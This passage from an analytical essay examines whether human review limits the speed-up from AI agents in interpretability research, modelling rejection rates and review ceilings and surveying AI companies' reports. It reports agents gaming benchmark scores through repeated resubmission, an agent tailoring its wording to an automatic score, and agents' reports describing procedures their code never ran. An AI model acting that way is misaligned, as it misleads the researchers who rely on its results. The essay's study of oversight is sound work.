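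Agents can also exploit the score. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cheating attempts, agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky result, and one of these attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. The case studies from Arcadia Impact describe a less deliberate problem, in which agents improved the metric but misunderstood the purpose of the task. Automatic scores for feature labels have a similar weakness, since they ranked careful human labels last.

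Proxy tasks are therefore better for checking claims about what an intervention does than claims about why a model acted as it did. They are least useful for problems that nobody has thought to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A report that a model has no hidden problems is a claim about failures of this kind.

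## Whether human review limits the speed-up from automation

Machines can do some of the checking, but people still have to do the rest, and some practitioners think this human review is now the limiting factor in automated interpretability. Goodfire wrote in 2025 that "human verification is the main bottleneck" to running more experiments with agents. In a talk that November, Chenhao Tan, one of MechEvalAgent's developers, said the difficulty had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

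Neither Goodfire nor Tan gave measurements, and both were offering solutions to the problem they described. Goodfire was releasing a notebook tool, and Tan was presenting a machine reviewer. Their claim is plausible, but how much review limits the gains from automation depends on how often findings fail and what a team does when they fail.

### The speed-up for one finding

The circuit study from the earlier comparison takes 40 hours by hand. With an agent, it takes a person one hour to set up and 2.3 hours to review. Only the 2.3 hours comes from measurement. If every finding passes, the speed-up is

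40 / (1 + 2.3) ≈ 12

If half the findings fail and a person redoes those by hand, the average human time is 23.3 hours, as before, and the speed-up is 1.7. If the agent instead keeps trying until a finding passes, it needs two attempts on average. That takes 6.6 hours of human time, for a speed-up of about 6.

The table shows the speed-up at other rejection rates, and what happens if review takes half as long.

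| Rejection rate | Person redoes failures | Same, with review time halved | Agent retries | Same, with review time halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.1 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 14.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

When people redo the failures, the rejection rate can matter far more than review time. Starting from a 50% rejection rate, halving the review time raises the speed-up from 1.7 to 1.8, while halving the rejection rate raises it to 3.0. The reason is clearer if the speed-up is written as

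h / (a + v + eh) = 1 / ((a + v)/h + e)

where h is the time by hand, a the set-up time, v the review time and e the rejection rate. However small a and v become, the result can't exceed 1/e. A team that redoes half of its agents' findings by hand can at most double its speed, even if review takes no time at all.

When the agent retries failures, review time matters about as much as the rejection rate. Halving either raises the speed-up from about 6x to just over 9x. Goodfire and Tan's description therefore fits best where a team retries or discards failures. For a team that redoes them by hand, the agents' accuracy is a bigger problem than review time.

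Retrying works less well than the table suggests if some questions are too hard for the agent. Suppose it always gets half of the questions right and always fails on the rest. If a team allows three attempts before doing the work by hand, each hard question takes 49.9 hours and the overall speed-up is 1.5, which is lower than if the team had given up on the agent after its first failure.

Retrying also raises the chance that the reviewer eventually accepts a wrong answer. If the reviewer misses 20% of errors and the agent always gets a question wrong, the chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong answer is 20% on the first attempt and 49% within three attempts.

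The one hour for set-up may also be optimistic. Goodfire's staff found that working with agents meant spending more time planning, writing down their thinking and assembling context. Much of what an agent would need to know about a project is in old Slack discussions or in researchers' memories of ideas that failed. If set-up took five hours instead of one, the best possible speed-up would fall from 12 to 5.5, even if review took no longer.

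### The weekly ceiling

A researcher who can spend 20 hours a week on review can check

20 / 2.3 ≈ 8.7

findings a week, however many agents are running. If half of them fail, about 4.3 pass. Setting up those 8.7 studies takes another 8.7 hours, so the researcher spends 28.7 hours altogether. Working by hand, the same person would finish one study in a 40-hour week. Review can therefore limit further gains even when the gain so far is large.

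Adding agents beyond this point mostly creates a backlog. If they produce 50 findings a week, about 41 go unchecked. After ten weeks the backlog would be 413 findings, and the researcher would need another 47 weeks to clear it even if the agents stopped.

A larger supply of findings does help if the researcher can choose which ones to check. Suppose half of the findings are wrong, and a machine reviewer flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones, the rates assumed in the earlier example of dividing up the checks. Of the findings it passes, 82% are sound. A researcher who checked only those would accept about 7.1 findings a week instead of 4.3, if human review caught the remaining errors. Even perfect selection would raise the number only to 8.7. To accept more than that, the team would need quicker checks or more reviewers.

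### Leaving experiments unreviewed

A backlog of unreviewed work may not matter much if nobody needs most of it. Goodfire's staff call unreviewed work "validation debt". They call software that nobody understands deep debt, because people have to keep using agents to change it, and unreviewed experiments shallow debt, because related work can go on without them.

A team does not have to check every experiment. A researcher might start ten exploratory runs, see that two look promising and never open the other eight. Goodfire recommends letting several agents explore the same open-ended question, since the effort is worthwhile if any one of them finds something useful. Somebody still has to work out which one did, but a first look at ten short reports takes much less time than ten full reviews.

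An unchecked result can waste more time once other work depends on it. Goodfire's staff say that one of the most common times to start several runs in parallel is right after a successful first experiment, to follow up on it. If the first result came from a bug, the follow-ups may be worthless. Setting up and reviewing ten of them would take 33 hours. If the first result has a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected waste is 16.5 hours, while checking that result first would take 2.3 hours.

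The waste could be smaller because a follow-up might reveal the bug or be useful for some other reason. But even if follow-ups to a wrong result kept 80% of their value, the expected waste would be 3.3 hours, so checking the result before building on it would still save time. Leaving an experiment unreviewed wastes little time only while nobody builds on it.

### What machine reviewers would have to prove

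Tan argued that automation won't advance interpretability unless researchers can also automate some of the evaluation. Machine reviewers already do part of this work in under half an hour per agent study. But, as Tan acknowledged, nobody knows how to evaluate an automated evaluator.

Measuring a machine reviewer's accuracy takes a lot of human review. To estimate to within ten percentage points that it catches 80% of wrong findings, at 95% confidence, a team needs

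1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

wrong findings that people have identified without the machine's help. If half of all findings are wrong, people would have to check about 124 to collect that many. At 2.3 hours each, this takes 285 hours, or 14 weeks for someone who reviews for 20 hours a week. The effort isn't all lost, because the team can use the findings that pass. But the estimate might no longer hold after the research agent changed, since a new agent could make different mistakes.

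Tan also mentioned that human reviewers may disagree about what it means for a study to generalise, which would leave no agreed answer to score the machine against.

Shorter checks could raise the limit without this preparation. If only a quarter of findings needed a full review and the rest needed 20 minutes, the average would be about 50 minutes, and 20 hours of review would cover 24 findings instead of 8.7. The 20-minute figure is an assumption, and short checks work only if the reviewer stays alert.

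### How volume weakens a check

Reviewers may respond to a growing backlog by spending less time on each finding. Suppose that 2.3 hours is enough to catch half of the wrong findings, which is roughly what the overlap between people and MechEvalAgent suggested for individual problems. Under Lijo's search formula, a reviewer who spends half as long would catch 29%. If half of all findings are wrong, a 20-hour week produces these results:

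| | 2.3 hours each | 1.15 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Findings checked | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| Sound findings accepted | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| Wrong findings accepted | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| Share of accepted findings that are wrong | 33% | 41% |

The faster reviewer accepts twice as many sound findings but nearly three times as many wrong ones. Judged only by the total number accepted, which more than doubles, this would look like a large improvement in productivity. The higher share of wrong findings may be acceptable for exploratory work, but probably not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

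The formula assumes that each minute of attention is as good as the last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that attention gets worse. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new measurements. Part of their argument is that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the same problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

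Tired reviewers also rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These shortcuts work especially badly for reviewing research. Fei and colleagues found that agents' reports often describe procedures that their code doesn't carry out. Most interpretability claims also have no unit test.

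Adding a machine reviewer can make people less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence from aviation and task monitoring that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag, and sometimes follow its wrong advice. This is called automation bias, and its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A person who sees that MechEvalAgent has passed a study may therefore look less hard for the errors it missed, which are the ones the team most needs a person to find.

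It is unclear how much of this applies to interpretability. Much of the concern is about people who have to approve an agent's actions while it works. Someone reviewing a finished circuit study can reread a cell or come back the next day. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a document is much easier than following a plan as an agent carries it out. But a finished notebook is rather like a document, so this reply is weaker for research review than for live supervision.

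### How reviewers lose practice

The risk that reviewers lose skill is harder to dismiss. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, which leaves them poorly prepared when they need to step in. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite more recent work on declining skills and critical thinking among people who use AI, including early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. The essay finding is weak evidence about experts checking attention heads, and nobody appears to have measured whether interpretability researchers get worse at review as they do fewer experiments themselves.

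The risk depends partly on how a team handles failures. If people redo half of the findings by hand, they spend 20 of every 23.3 hours doing interpretability themselves, so they get plenty of practice. If the agent retries until something passes, they get none. Retrying gives a speed-up of 6, but it removes the work through which reviewers learned to recognize a bug or a backup head. This is worse for newcomers, who may never learn the work well enough to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people need solid knowledge of a field before they can take over when automation fails.

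They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. This need not reduce the number of findings checked at the weekly ceiling, where set-up and review take 28.7 hours of a 40-hour week. The remaining 11.3 hours would allow one 40-hour study by hand about every three and a half weeks. A researcher with meetings and other duties would manage fewer of these studies.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This method would work well for feature labels. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each label could check 240 in 20 hours, and if one in ten had a planted error, those 24 errors would give a rough estimate of the catch rate within a week. The method would be much slower for circuit studies. Planting an error in one of every ten studies would give about 11 errors in three months, and if the reviewer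 caught about half of them, the estimated catch rate would be uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way.

Other remedies need less data. A reviewer can write down a judgement before seeing the agent's conclusion, which makes it harder for the conclusion to influence them. A team can also bar people from reviewing findings they would benefit from accepting, and can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure.

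They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on human approvals, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis, but Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent did something similar when it tailored its wording to an automatic score.

### What AI companies report

Large AI companies use agents on a far greater scale, so their research might show whether human review starts to limit the speed-up from automation. But they have mostly published figures on how much work AI does, and fewer on how long people spend checking it.

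*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report from Google, concludes that the company's AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end. Google had automated some parts, but people remained involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much time people spent on each change, and a person might have typed one sentence of guidance or written half the code. It therefore can't show whether human attention slowed the work down.

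A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. His claim is compatible with people steering most changes, but harder to reconcile with the October finding of no significant acceleration.

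Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how people and AI had carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. It rated none of the work as fully autonomous, and more than 90% as at least a collaboration between people and AI.

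If Claude's 26% had required no human time at all and everything else had taken as long as before, the speed-up would have been only

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

A larger gain would have to come from help with the work that people still led.

The same article gives the most specific figures on human review. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Reading all 100,000 at five minutes each would take 208 people working full time. Anthropic has kept human review from limiting its agents by having people read very few of these transcripts. But the monitoring looks for dangerous or otherwise concerning actions, and an agent could misinterpret an experiment without doing anything it would flag.

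METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. According to Globaia, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

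Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This seems to count against the claim that human review limits the speed-up. However, outsiders can't examine METR's reasoning closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

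OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still judged which ideas and results to pursue.

According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If people had to redo every failure, the 1/e limit would cap the speed-up at 4.8 for the training-run checks, 1.9 for the research tasks overall and 1.3 for the inference coding. Using an agent for a three-hour research task would then save time only if set-up and review took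 less than 83 minutes. None of these limits accounts for partial work that a person could finish.

### Why the company figures may not carry over to interpretability

The main difference is how researchers find out they were wrong. A company that trains models can test a proposed change by training with it and measuring the result. If the change improves the model, the company benefits even if the agent's explanation of it is false. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where success is relatively easy to measure. An interpretability agent often produces only an explanation, and a false one may go unnoticed until somebody tests it or builds on it.

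Company-wide figures also combine different kinds of work. Watching a training run and fixing a data pipeline both count as AI research, and a person can often confirm quickly that an agent has done them properly. If agents took over all such work but none of the interpretation, the company-wide figures would improve while circuit studies took as long as before.

In some ways interpretability should be easier to automate than research on training large models. Tan called it a "dream problem" for research agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many claims with causal interventions. Huang's experiments on GPT-2 small took only minutes, whereas a company may need far more time and computing power to learn whether a change to a large training run worked. For interpretability on small models, the slow part is therefore more likely to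 be deciding what an experiment shows, which is also where there are still the fewest reliable substitutes for human judgment.
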